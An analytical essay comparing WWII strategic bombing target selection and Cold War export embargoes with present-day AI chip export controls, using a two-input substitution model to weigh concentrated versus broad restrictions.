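Ball bearings looked like an ideal target because plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply, and every kind of fast-moving machinery needed them. Rostow says that the planners had also studied rubber, copper, aluminium, textiles, steel and grinding wheels, and judged attacking bearings the most efficient way to affect German war production as a whole. Attacking oil or railways would have meant bombing hundreds of targets, too many for the bomber force of 1943. The planners did not expect a bearing shortage to stop fighter production, since Germany would almost certainly give fighter production priority. Many airmen never understood this and spoke of fighters and bearings as if they were a single target.

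On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. In September the town's plants produced 35 percent as much as before the raid. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers, of which 62 were lost and another 138 damaged. No air force could sustain such losses, so the Americans stopped flying that deep into Germany without fighter escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

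The raids achieved less than the damage at Schweinfurt suggests. The town made half of Germany's bearings, so a 65 percent fall there reduced the national supply by about a third. By the unit's method, a cut of that size would take between eight and fifteen months to halve the fighter force. The estimate is eight months if the cushion is a fixed delay, and fifteen if it is a stock that lasts three times as long when the shortage is a third as large. The invasion of France came less than ten months after the first raid, so the attack could barely have succeeded in time even if Germany had made no effort to recover.

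Germany made a very large effort to restore production. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and he dispersed the industry to other sites. Machine tools had survived the bombing much better than the buildings around them. Designers substituted other types of bearing wherever they could, and manufacturers drew on substantial stocks. By autumn 1944 production was back to its level before the raids, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

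The stocks of bearings were a particular surprise because, according to *The CBO Plan*, British and American experts had believed that storing bearings was impractical and that firms had not done it. The Washington committee relied heavily on American industry as a model for German industry, which misled it about machine tools too. American manufacturers replaced their tools quickly, but German manufacturers kept theirs for many years and had built up a comfortable reserve.

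This is good evidence against attacking a target briefly and then leaving it. It is weaker evidence about whether bearings were a good target, because the Allies never attacked them with the persistence their own principle required. The campaign against bearings used about 12,000 tons of bombs in total, half of one percent of the Allied tonnage dropped in the European war.

### Olson's objection and the attack on oil

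The economist Mancur Olson offered a more general explanation in 1962, arguing that an indispensable product can still be a poor target because an economy that loses part of its supply gives up the least valuable uses first. Suppose a country makes 100 units of bearings a month. It puts 40 into machines that could manage with a simpler part or whose buyers could wait, and 60 into weapons that cannot run without them. If an attack destroys 30 units, the country can still make all its weapons. If an attack destroys 70, it can make only half of them. Bearings are essential to the weapons in both cases, so a planner cannot judge how much harm a partial loss will do just by knowing that a product is essential.

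The wartime analysts knew this in principle. In 1942, before the Washington committee existed, the air force's intelligence staff was trying to find the point at which a shortage would begin to hurt the German front line, and it checked industry's first answers. American railway experts said that any loss of capacity would have a serious effect, but further study suggested that the United States could lose almost a third without harming the war effort. The staff put the threshold for German railways at 31 percent. The committee later asked the same question about bearings, but it had the wrong facts.

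Oil tests Olson's argument, since Germany lost most of an indispensable product and its forces suffered badly. In February 1944 the Enemy Objectives Unit counted 23 synthetic oil plants, which mostly made fuel from coal, and 31 refineries. These 54 plants accounted for over 90 percent of the refined and synthetic oil available to Germany and its allies. Stocks would last only a few months. Until then the air forces had considered 50 or 60 targets too many to attack, but the defeat of the German fighters was making that number feasible.

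General Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, turned the plan down in March because nobody could guarantee that a loss of oil would weaken German forces in the west any sooner than a month after the landing. He chose to attack the French railways first. The bombers made preliminary attacks on synthetic oil plants on 12 and 28 May and began the main campaign after the landing in June. The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Their aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, a loss of 97 percent.

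Germany gave up some less urgent uses first, as Olson's argument predicts. It cut the time for running in new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and further reduced pilot training, although less practised pilots are easier to shoot down. But supplies had been tight throughout the war, so Germany had few harmless ways left to save fuel, and cutting less urgent uses could not make up for a loss of over 90 percent. Stocks were practically gone within six months. In December the German army launched its counter-offensive in the west without enough fuel to finish it, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many tank units ran out of fuel.

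Nitrogen is a clearer example of which users lost their supply first. Farmers needed it for fertiliser and arms factories for explosives, and much of Germany's supply came from the synthetic oil plants. The bombing reduced monthly output from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 during 1944. Agriculture had received 54 percent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. Officials first planned to cut this share to 25 percent and then to nothing, which kept the explosives factories supplied for a while. Taking all of the farmers' share could make up for a fall in output to about 34,500 tons a month, but output fell well below that. By the end of the year the explosives factories were short too, and they began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

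Olson's argument therefore holds up well as a warning about the size of the loss, but not as a reason never to attack something essential. The enemy can absorb small cuts by giving up uses it hardly misses, but past a certain point, further cuts affect the uses the attacker wants to stop.

The Allies had to keep bombing to hold the supply below that point. Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, resumed partial production about ten days after the first raid, and reached 75 percent of capacity in early July after the second. The Allies attacked it 22 times over a year, and its production averaged 9 percent of capacity in that time. They dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, one and a half times the tonnage used in the whole campaign against bearings. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing, dispersing and burying its oil industry, but the plants were so large and complex that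 engineers could not easily split them into small workshops as they had done with bearing production.

### Railways, and the trouble with rankings

The planners' ranking looks worst for transport. The Survey called the attack on railways and waterways the decisive blow that completely disorganised the German economy. Yet the Washington committee had ranked transport ninth in 1943, and the Allies' list of six target systems, drawn up from the committee's report, left out railways.

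*Air Power's Missed Opportunity* (McMorrow, 2018), a Naval War College paper by a US Air Force major, argues that German railways became more important while the planners paid them less attention. From 1942 German managers cleared stockpiled parts off factory floors to make room for production, so a late delivery now stopped an assembly line. Then the bombing of aircraft plants led the industry to disperse from 27 production centres to 729 smaller sites. Messerschmitt, a leading aircraft maker, moved work from its main plant at Augsburg to more than 50 factories. Dispersal protected the sites from bombs, but parts now had to travel between them by rail. Coal generated about 80 percent of the country's electricity, and trains carried about 90 percent of the coal. The planners had therefore helped to create a weakness that was missing from their list, which was based on the economy before these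 changes.

Heavy attacks on the German railways began in September 1944. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August to 550,000 before Christmas and 214,000 in early March 1945. Coal could no longer reach the factories, and the railways began to run out of coal to run on.

This does not mean that the Allies should have started with railways. *The CBO Plan* doubts that an earlier campaign could have worked, because a rail network has many routes and recovers quickly from scattered damage. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 in the second half of 1944. Ranking transport ninth may have been reasonable until the bomber force grew. McMorrow also overstates the decline when he writes that the Allies ranked transport ever lower, since his own table has it back in third place in September 1944.

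The economists had the most careful theory of target selection, but they opposed general attacks on railways, the campaign that the Survey judged decisive. They wanted to cut off the battlefield by destroying bridges, which had some success. In May 1944 a handful of fighter-bombers destroyed the bridge at Vernon, and by the day of the landing no Seine bridge between Paris and the sea was usable. The economists were still arguing against bombing German rail yards in April 1945.

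Differing aims explain some of this disagreement. The Survey also reported that the Allied armies overran the German front lines before the full effects of the economic collapse had reached them. A planner had good reason to prefer oil if the aim was to stop tanks that winter, and railways if it was to bring down the economy.

But experts also disagreed about the facts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* (2010), by the military historian Phillip Meilinger, notes that the two best-informed agencies looked at the same data on the German economy and came to opposite conclusions about oil and rail. Historians have continued to disagree, even with access to German records. One argues that coal and railways should have come first, another favours oil, and an American general who helped plan the bombing thought it should have been electricity.

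The Allies left Germany's power stations alone, partly because they believed that the country could switch power from one region to another. The Survey found that this was wrong, that 45 plants had almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity, and that German officials worried in secret meetings that the Allies would notice this weakness. The case for bombing the plants looks strong on paper, but so did the case for bombing ball-bearing factories in 1943, and nobody knows how well Germany would have coped through repairs and rationing.

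### Seeing damage from a distance

Allied planners could see a ruined factory roof in an aerial photograph but not the undamaged machines underneath. Photographs of rail yards did not show how much freight was moving. McMorrow reports that the best evidence on this came from documents the Allies captured in Paris in August 1944, which showed French electricity production falling along with coal shipments. Germany also had reasons to mislead. Hitler once ordered officials not to contradict a *New York Times* story that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, because he wanted to give that impression.

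*The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945* describes destruction as the output of a production function whose inputs include bomb tonnage, navigation, escorts, weather and German defences. If the other inputs stay the same, each extra ton of bombs should eventually add less destruction than the one before. The wartime data cannot settle whether this happened. Even for aircraft factories, the two air forces' records provide only 43 monthly observations, hardly more than the number of factors that changed during the war. There is also no agreed measure of destruction, because a factory can reopen somewhere else.

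### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

After 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that was not based on a treaty. Its members kept lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to communist countries. Embargo planners, like bombing planners, have to choose which inputs to target, but embargo lists tend to name goods that a customs officer can recognise, such as a particular type of computer.

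A task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), which advises the Pentagon, thought this put the emphasis in the wrong place. The main conclusion of the Bucy report, as it is usually called after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who led the task force, was that controlling design and manufacturing know-how was "absolutely vital" to American technological superiority. The report also ranked key equipment, meaning the machines that make and test advanced products, ahead of the finished products.

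Selling the Soviet Union a computer adds one computer to its stock, and that computer will wear out. Selling it a way of making computers lets it produce more of them for years, and Soviet engineers can copy the method to other factories and improve it. Even a product more advanced than anything the buyer can make may teach the buyer little about how to make another.

Bucy's task force considered know-how more important than key equipment, but the controls it advised on know-how were harder to enforce. Know-how can spread through a training course, a conference paper or an engineer who changes jobs, whereas a machine has to be shipped across a border and few companies may be able to build it.

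Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described Soviet gains in computers, lasers and radars, and in microelectronics the acquisition of "complete industrial processes and equipment". If that was accurate, the Soviet Union had obtained what the Bucy report considered most important to protect. Although the task force had tried to focus attention on what mattered most, the Reagan administration sought to widen the policy. It proposed stricter export controls, more work against industrial espionage and a longer list of critical technologies. It also wanted to influence universities so that the Soviet Union would gain less access to American research through the free exchange of information.

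The main criticism of the controls was their cost to the United States and its friends. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the controls in 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported its findings. Foreign customers turned to other sources partly because of delays and extra costs, but the committee considered their belief that the United States was not a reliable supplier more important. American attempts to control oil and gas equipment over the strong objections of allied governments had made that belief more credible.

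Defenders of the controls could point to the Western lead of five to ten years over the Soviet Union that the same committee acknowledged. But the lead does not show how much the embargo contributed, since the Soviet economy struggled to turn research into products for many other reasons. The committee also cited Pentagon studies estimating that, with access to the technology the controls denied it, the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and the United States would have to spend between $7.3 billion and $14.6 billion more on defence to keep up. Both ends of the American range are 14.6 times those of the Soviet range, so the studies apparently applied one fixed multiplier to a rough estimate of Soviet savings. If so, the larger figures are not separate evidence that the controls were worth their cost.

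### From bombers to export licences

Refusing to sell AI chips resembles the embargo much more than the bombing. Bombs pushed German oil production far below its earlier level while battle kept using up fuel and aircraft. A country refused new chips keeps the ones it has and mainly loses growth in computing capacity, so a sudden collapse like that of German aviation fuel is unlikely. Olson's argument still applies, because a country short of chips can first take them from its least valuable projects.

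The Bucy report's reasoning applies especially well to chipmaking, because a single chipmaking machine adds to the supply of chips for years and is large enough to control. It applies less well to model weights, because a stolen model is ready to run, whereas Soviet engineers who received a manufacturing process still had to learn it and build a factory around it.

| | Earlier contests | What carries over to AI | What does not |
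|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction against refusal to sell | Bombers reduced existing output; the embargo withheld additions | Stocks and substitutes delay the effect, and governments must keep closing new routes of supply | Refusal leaves installed chips and working factories intact |
| Copyable inputs | German engineers could rebuild from what they knew; Soviet engineers could reuse a process | Equipment is easier to withhold than methods | Weights and data can spread worldwide in one download |
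| Suppliers who lose revenue | The Allies had no German sales to lose; American exporters lost customers to foreign firms | Lost sales pay for less research and help competitors | Buyers have no other source of EUV machines, so they cannot switch as easily |
| Peacetime retaliation | Germany was already at war with the attackers; the embargo caused friction mainly with allies | Controls still need allied support | China can restrict minerals that Western industry needs |
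| Quality of feedback | Photographs showed buildings better than output; many records became available only after surrender | Outsiders can see large sites more easily than what happens inside them | Published models give early evidence of capability, but no surrender will open the rival's files |

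## A few critical inputs or aggregate capability

The economists in wartime London looked for the fewest targets that would achieve a stated aim. A government that restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment but leaves most other inputs alone is doing much the same. The alternative is to focus on aggregate capability, a country's overall ability to build and use AI, which includes skills, institutions and adoption. A government that chose this would restrict a wider range of a rival's inputs or focus on its own economy instead.

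### The case for concentrating

A new export control requires people who understand the product, a definition that customs officers can apply, and agreement from allied governments whose companies sell the same product. Officials have to arrange most of this before they can stop any shipments, so each input added to the list creates a fixed amount of work and takes inspectors away from the other inputs.

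Concentrating on a few inputs is also attractive if AI inputs are useful only in combination. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, draw diagrams of how a country builds up AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, each with its own delay. A country may add chips quickly for a while and then find that it lacks the power or cooling water to run them. By the same reasoning, a country with plenty of power and engineers gets little from either without chips, so whoever controls the chips doesn't need to control the other inputs. The diagrams contain no data and only spell out the reasoning. They also point to a difficulty with it, because a country with enough chips for ten data centres but enough electricity for only six could lose a third of its chips and still run six. A government that restricts another country's inputs has to know which one is scarcest, and that can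 change.

The small number of suppliers makes deep cuts in supply possible. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) contrasts AI with oil, which a country can buy in many markets. Pottinger (2026), a former US deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that the American advantage in AI computing was large and growing, and that Chinese leaders were struggling to address it. He was arguing for keeping the controls and disputing a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that China would win the AI race. Nvidia wants to sell in China. But a widening gap in chips does not measure how much less capable Chinese AI is as a result.

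Concentration is most valuable if a short lead can become a lasting one. This could happen if AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, based partly on engineers' own reports, and they think the true value has been rising. On these numbers a two-year lead in chips is not yet decisive, though a government might reasonably pay something to insure against the possibility that it becomes so.

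### The case for aggregate capability

A rival that loses one input will look for others. Del Sozzo et al. describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, Nvidia chips with slower connections between them, by rearranging the computation to compensate. Huawei makes a weaker domestic alternative, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee that China was also extracting trade secrets from American companies to make up for its shortage of compute. Del Sozzo et al. add that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping technology from spreading, and see little evidence that the gaps these controls create last long.

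Better methods are the hardest substitute to block. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest enforceable controls would not stop progress in language models. Chips still matter, however. The other half of Barnett's innovations needed more than those limits allowed, and among innovations that used significant resources, the compute requirement doubled every year. A method that took little compute to invent may also still need many chips when it is used to train a large model.

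The broader argument is that countries gain power by using a technology widely, whether or not they invented it. Jeffrey Ding, who with Dafoe considered the infrastructure logic the most central for AI, developed this view in a 2024 book. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of the book and Ding's reply. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and combine well with other inventions. According to Ding, the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest becomes the economic leader. In an older theory, the leader is the country that dominates a few new, fast-growing industries.

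A new technology spreads mainly through training, because adapting it to each industry takes many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. Schools and professional bodies make the necessary knowledge teachable, more firms adopt the technology, and productivity eventually rises across the economy. In Britain during the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and trade associations supported a large class of engineers who brought machinery into many kinds of factory. Germany later had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and seemed likely to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and US productivity rose sharply in the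 1990s.

The Japanese case is the most informative, because the older theory predicted a change of leadership that never happened. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks a simpler explanation is that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, while China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to do the same. Ding answers that Japan came closer than this implies. In the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent, whereas China's total is now around 65 percent. These figures are good evidence that Japan was a serious challenger, but they do not show that slow adoption of computers held it back. Kang also blames decades of avoided economic reform, and a single case is not enough to separate the effects of the two.

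Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits take decades to arrive, longer than politicians plan for. Ding points to researchers who identify such technologies early by counting how many patent fields use their vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. This seems the most serious doubt about applying the theory to AI. If AI systems can do the work of adapting AI to each industry, a country may need fewer trained engineers and more chips.

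Ding claims less than some of his readers do. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European trade policy institute, he said that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power, only how technology helped it lead in productivity. He compares how well countries spread a technology, and does not test what happens when a rival cuts off an input. His comparisons offer little guidance to a government worried about who will have the best model for cyber operations in two years, and are more relevant to one worried about who will be richer in 2050. Ding thinks the United States is well placed for that longer contest if it does not become preoccupied with leaks.

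China's aims support his emphasis. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to strengthen many sectors, rather than artificial general intelligence. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) summarises a talk in which the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk divided the competition into frontier capability, adoption, spread abroad and resilience, and put the United States clearly ahead on the first. But Chinese models' share of the tokens used worldwide rose from roughly 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026, while the chip controls were in force. Still, a shortage of chips can slow adoption as well as the training of new models.

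### A model with two inputs

The two camps disagree mainly about how easily a rival can replace an input it loses. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using twice as much compute per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, they are useful only in a fixed ratio, like car bodies and engines.

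A standard formula that keeps σ constant is

output = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here x and y are the quantities of the two inputs, such as compute and research labour, and the coefficients of ½ weight them equally. Both inputs start at 1, so output starts at 1. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, and output is the square root of the product xy.

A 90 percent cut reduces x to 0.1. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 1/5.5, or 0.18. If σ is 1, output is √0.1, or 0.32. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½√0.1 + ½)², or 0.43. The same loss of compute therefore reduces output much less when researchers can make up for it.

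Comparing this with a broader policy requires an assumption about cost. Suppose the cost of cutting an input equals the square of the fraction cut, because stopping the first shipments is easier than catching the last smugglers. A 90 percent cut then costs 0.9² = 0.81. Spending half of that on each input allows a cut of √0.405, or 64 percent, to both. Each input then falls to 0.36, and so does output, whatever the value of σ, because the two inputs are still in their original ratio and neither has to replace the other.

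| σ | Output after cutting one input by 90% | Output after cutting both by 64% | Does more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Concentration |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Concentration |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.36 | Breadth |

The two policies do equal damage when σ is about 1.27. That number depends heavily on the other assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change to the example | σ | One input cut | Both cut |
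|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rises in proportion to the cut | 2 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Controlling a second input uses up a quarter of the budget | 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Compute has a weight of two thirds | 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| AI systems on the same chips do half the research work | 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| The budget allows only a 50% cut to one input | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The first four changes make concentration the better policy even though σ is 2. The second quantifies the argument about limited enforcement. The weight of two thirds is plausible, since under this formula a cost-minimising firm spends on each input in proportion to its weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. The change to research work may matter more in future, because when AI does part of that work, losing chips also reduces the labour available for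 research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

As the last row shows, even with σ at 0.5, concentrating on one input works better than spreading cuts only if the government can cut that input by more than about 59 percent. With σ at 1, the threshold is about 83 percent. Shallower cuts leave too much of the input for its scarcity to matter, which is close to Olson's point about bearings, and easy early cuts to a second input then do more damage.

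The model does not account for time, but σ is likely to be higher over longer periods because a laboratory that cannot replace missing chips this month may redesign its methods within two years. The model also assumes that a government can reduce either input equally easily, when in practice it cannot take away 64 percent of a rival's researchers. Finally, it ignores the harm to the government's own industry.

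A country's σ can also differ from a company's. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites the economist Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 finding that an economy can behave as though σ were 1 even if every producer uses inputs in fixed proportions (σ = 0). This happens because work moves from producers that need a lot of the scarce input to those that need less. Evidence from individual AI companies may therefore understate how well a country can adapt.

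### Estimates for compute and researchers

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then tried to produce one. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They used these to measure how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

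Their basic estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In the original example, that value would leave output at 0.46 after a 90 percent cut in compute, and breadth would be clearly better than concentration. Their second estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that laboratories need compute and researchers in fixed proportions. The same cut would then reduce output to 0.10, and concentration would be far better.

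The estimates disagree because one counts raw computing power and the other counts experiments on models nearly as large as the best current ones. By either measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of raw computing power fell steeply relative to the cost of staff, and the companies used much more of it, as buyers do with substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models that large, and those models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something that is becoming relatively expensive probably cannot do without it.

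Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the basic version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not change the result, but the result changes completely. The second version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout the data, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

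A constant error in the fraction would not matter because the regression absorbs it, but a change in the fraction over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is a ratio of experiments to training of nine to one instead of one to three. Differences in definition may explain part of this, but it is hard to be very confident that the ratio stayed fixed for a decade.

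The high estimate is less secure than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would make concentration the better policy in the original example, with output at 0.29.

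Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive". They would prefer an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of compute and research labour. Since that is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, assumes that research tasks are complements, with σ between 0 and 1. But this assumption concerns tasks rather than compute and labour, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

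So σ for AI research could be well above or well below the point where the answer changes. All of these figures concern research at leading companies. They do not measure how well a country can replace chips with other inputs to serve millions of users or spread AI through its hospitals and factories.

### Restricting an input together with its substitutes

A government that doubts it can predict σ can try to lower it by controlling the closest substitutes as well. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, recommended something like this when he told Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). For chips, the substitutes include weaker chips bought in bulk, chips rented abroad and equipment to make chips at home. Distillation, which means training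 one model on another's outputs, also replaces some compute.

The two-input formula can show how much more a government gains by restricting both owned and rented chips than by restricting owned chips alone. Suppose that a rival owns half its computing power and rents the other half abroad, that owned and rented compute are interchangeable, that nobody can restrict the rival's researchers, and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers is 0.5. Total compute and output both start at 1. If the government spends its whole budget on a 90 percent cut in owned chips, compute falls only to 0.55 and output to 0.71. If it splits the budget and cuts owned and rented chips by 64 percent each, compute falls to 0.36 and output to 0.53. The real difference would probably be larger, because a rival that could no longer buy chips would rent more of them.

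This still concentrates controls, but on a function instead of a product. Every substitute has substitutes of its own, so a government that keeps adding them to the list ends up trying to control everything. An item belongs on the list only if the rival could switch to it on a large scale and officials could restrict it.

### Choosing, and noticing when the focus is too narrow

A reasonable rule is for a government to concentrate on an input when it can cut a rival's supply by well over half, keep it cut for as long as the aim requires, and control the substitutes that would replace most of the loss. The substitutes it doesn't control should be poor ones, with σ around 1 or lower. If the government can make only small cuts, or if its aim is economic leadership over decades, it is better to build capability across many inputs, mostly at home, because a government can train its own engineers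 far more easily than it can prevent a rival from training any.

The rule favours controlling chips if the goal is to slow a rival's frontier training over about two years, provided that the controls also cover renting and smuggling. Because σ is uncertain, expectations for these controls should be modest, and adoption at home still deserves attention. Adoption relies more on teachers and companies than on export inspectors, so the two policies compete for money less than the model implies.

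A focus on a few critical inputs has become too narrow if the rival's total compute keeps pace even though it is buying fewer of the restricted chips. This is the most direct sign, and another is a fast decline in the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the lower rate, better methods make up for a tenfold loss of compute in about two years, and at the higher rate in about seven months. The decline matters more when the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach than when the aim is to stay ahead.

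A government should also reconsider if the rival's chips sit idle for lack of electricity or customers, because chips are then no longer its scarcest input. It should do the same if the rival gains ground in adoption or exports while its best models still lag. Späth expects that most countries could do this, since open models have tended to come close to the frontier within months and are good enough for many purposes. Controls may also begin to damage the aggregate capability of the country that imposes them. Ding gives the example of barring Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

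## Restricting chips: which stage of the supply chain to control

A government that concentrates on chips must also choose which stage of the supply chain to restrict. It can withhold the machines that make chips, the memory packaged with them, the services of chip factories, the finished processors, or the use of processors rented in another country. Restrictions on finished or rented chips work sooner than restrictions on machines, but far more companies could help a rival evade them.

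### Existing chips and new ones

Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power, adds 60 units a year, and loses 10 percent of its stock each year as chips fail or become too old to be worth running. After one year it has 90 + 60 = 150 units, and after two years 135 + 60 = 195. The table compares this with a policy that halves the yearly additions and one that stops them.

| Policy | Added per year | After one year | After two years | Eventual level |
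|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 60 | 150 | 195 | 600 |
| Inflow halved | 30 | 120 | 138 | 300 |
| Inflow stopped | 0 | 90 | 81 | 0 |

Controls mainly slow the growth of a rival's chip stock. Halving the inflow leaves the rival after two years with 29 percent less than it would otherwise have had, but still 38 percent more than it started with. Even with no inflow, it loses only 19 of its original 100 units in that time. The effect grows if the government keeps enforcing the control for many years. The stock eventually settles at the level where yearly losses equal yearly additions, and halving the additions halves that level.

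The example holds the additions constant, but they have been growing quickly, so it understates how much a country loses when it cannot buy new chips.

Unlike a buyer, a customer who rents computing power keeps no chips when the rental ends. If a rival owns 81 units of computing power and rents another 60, a government that can end the rentals can remove those 60 units at once.

### American rules since 2022

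The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, began with both ends of the manufacturing process. It described its controls of October 2022 and October 2023 as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them. Later rules covered the stages in between, and then rented chips.

| Date | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips | Equipment, finished chips |
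| October 2023 | Tighter versions of both | Equipment, finished chips |
| December 2024 | New control on high-bandwidth memory; wider reach over foreign-made equipment | Memory, equipment |
| January 2025 | Worldwide "diffusion" framework, never enforced; checks on chip factories' customers | Finished chips, fabrication |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China | Finished chips |
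| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries | Remote access, finished chips, fabrication |

The diffusion framework was the most ambitious of these. Earlier rules had mostly targeted China and a few other countries. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the framework also covered how many chips other countries could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, but BIS did not formally remove it for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the uncertainty during that period about which parts still applied.

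Congress may soon add to these rules. In early December 2026, three bills cleared the last objection to being included in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment sold by allied countries, and the Chip Security Act deals with tracking chips after export. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. None was law at that point, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The White House had commented on the drafts without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

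If world capacity kept doubling every nine months, three quarters of the capacity in use at the end of the eighteen-month ban would have been built during it.

### Chipmaking equipment and its servicing

According to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, the US and Dutch governments have blocked the sale of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China since 2019. China still makes chips with immersion lithography, an older technique that uses deep ultraviolet light. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the equipment controls have kept SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at an older manufacturing generation. The controls have therefore limited how good Chinese chips are and how cheaply China can mass-produce them, but they have not stopped production.

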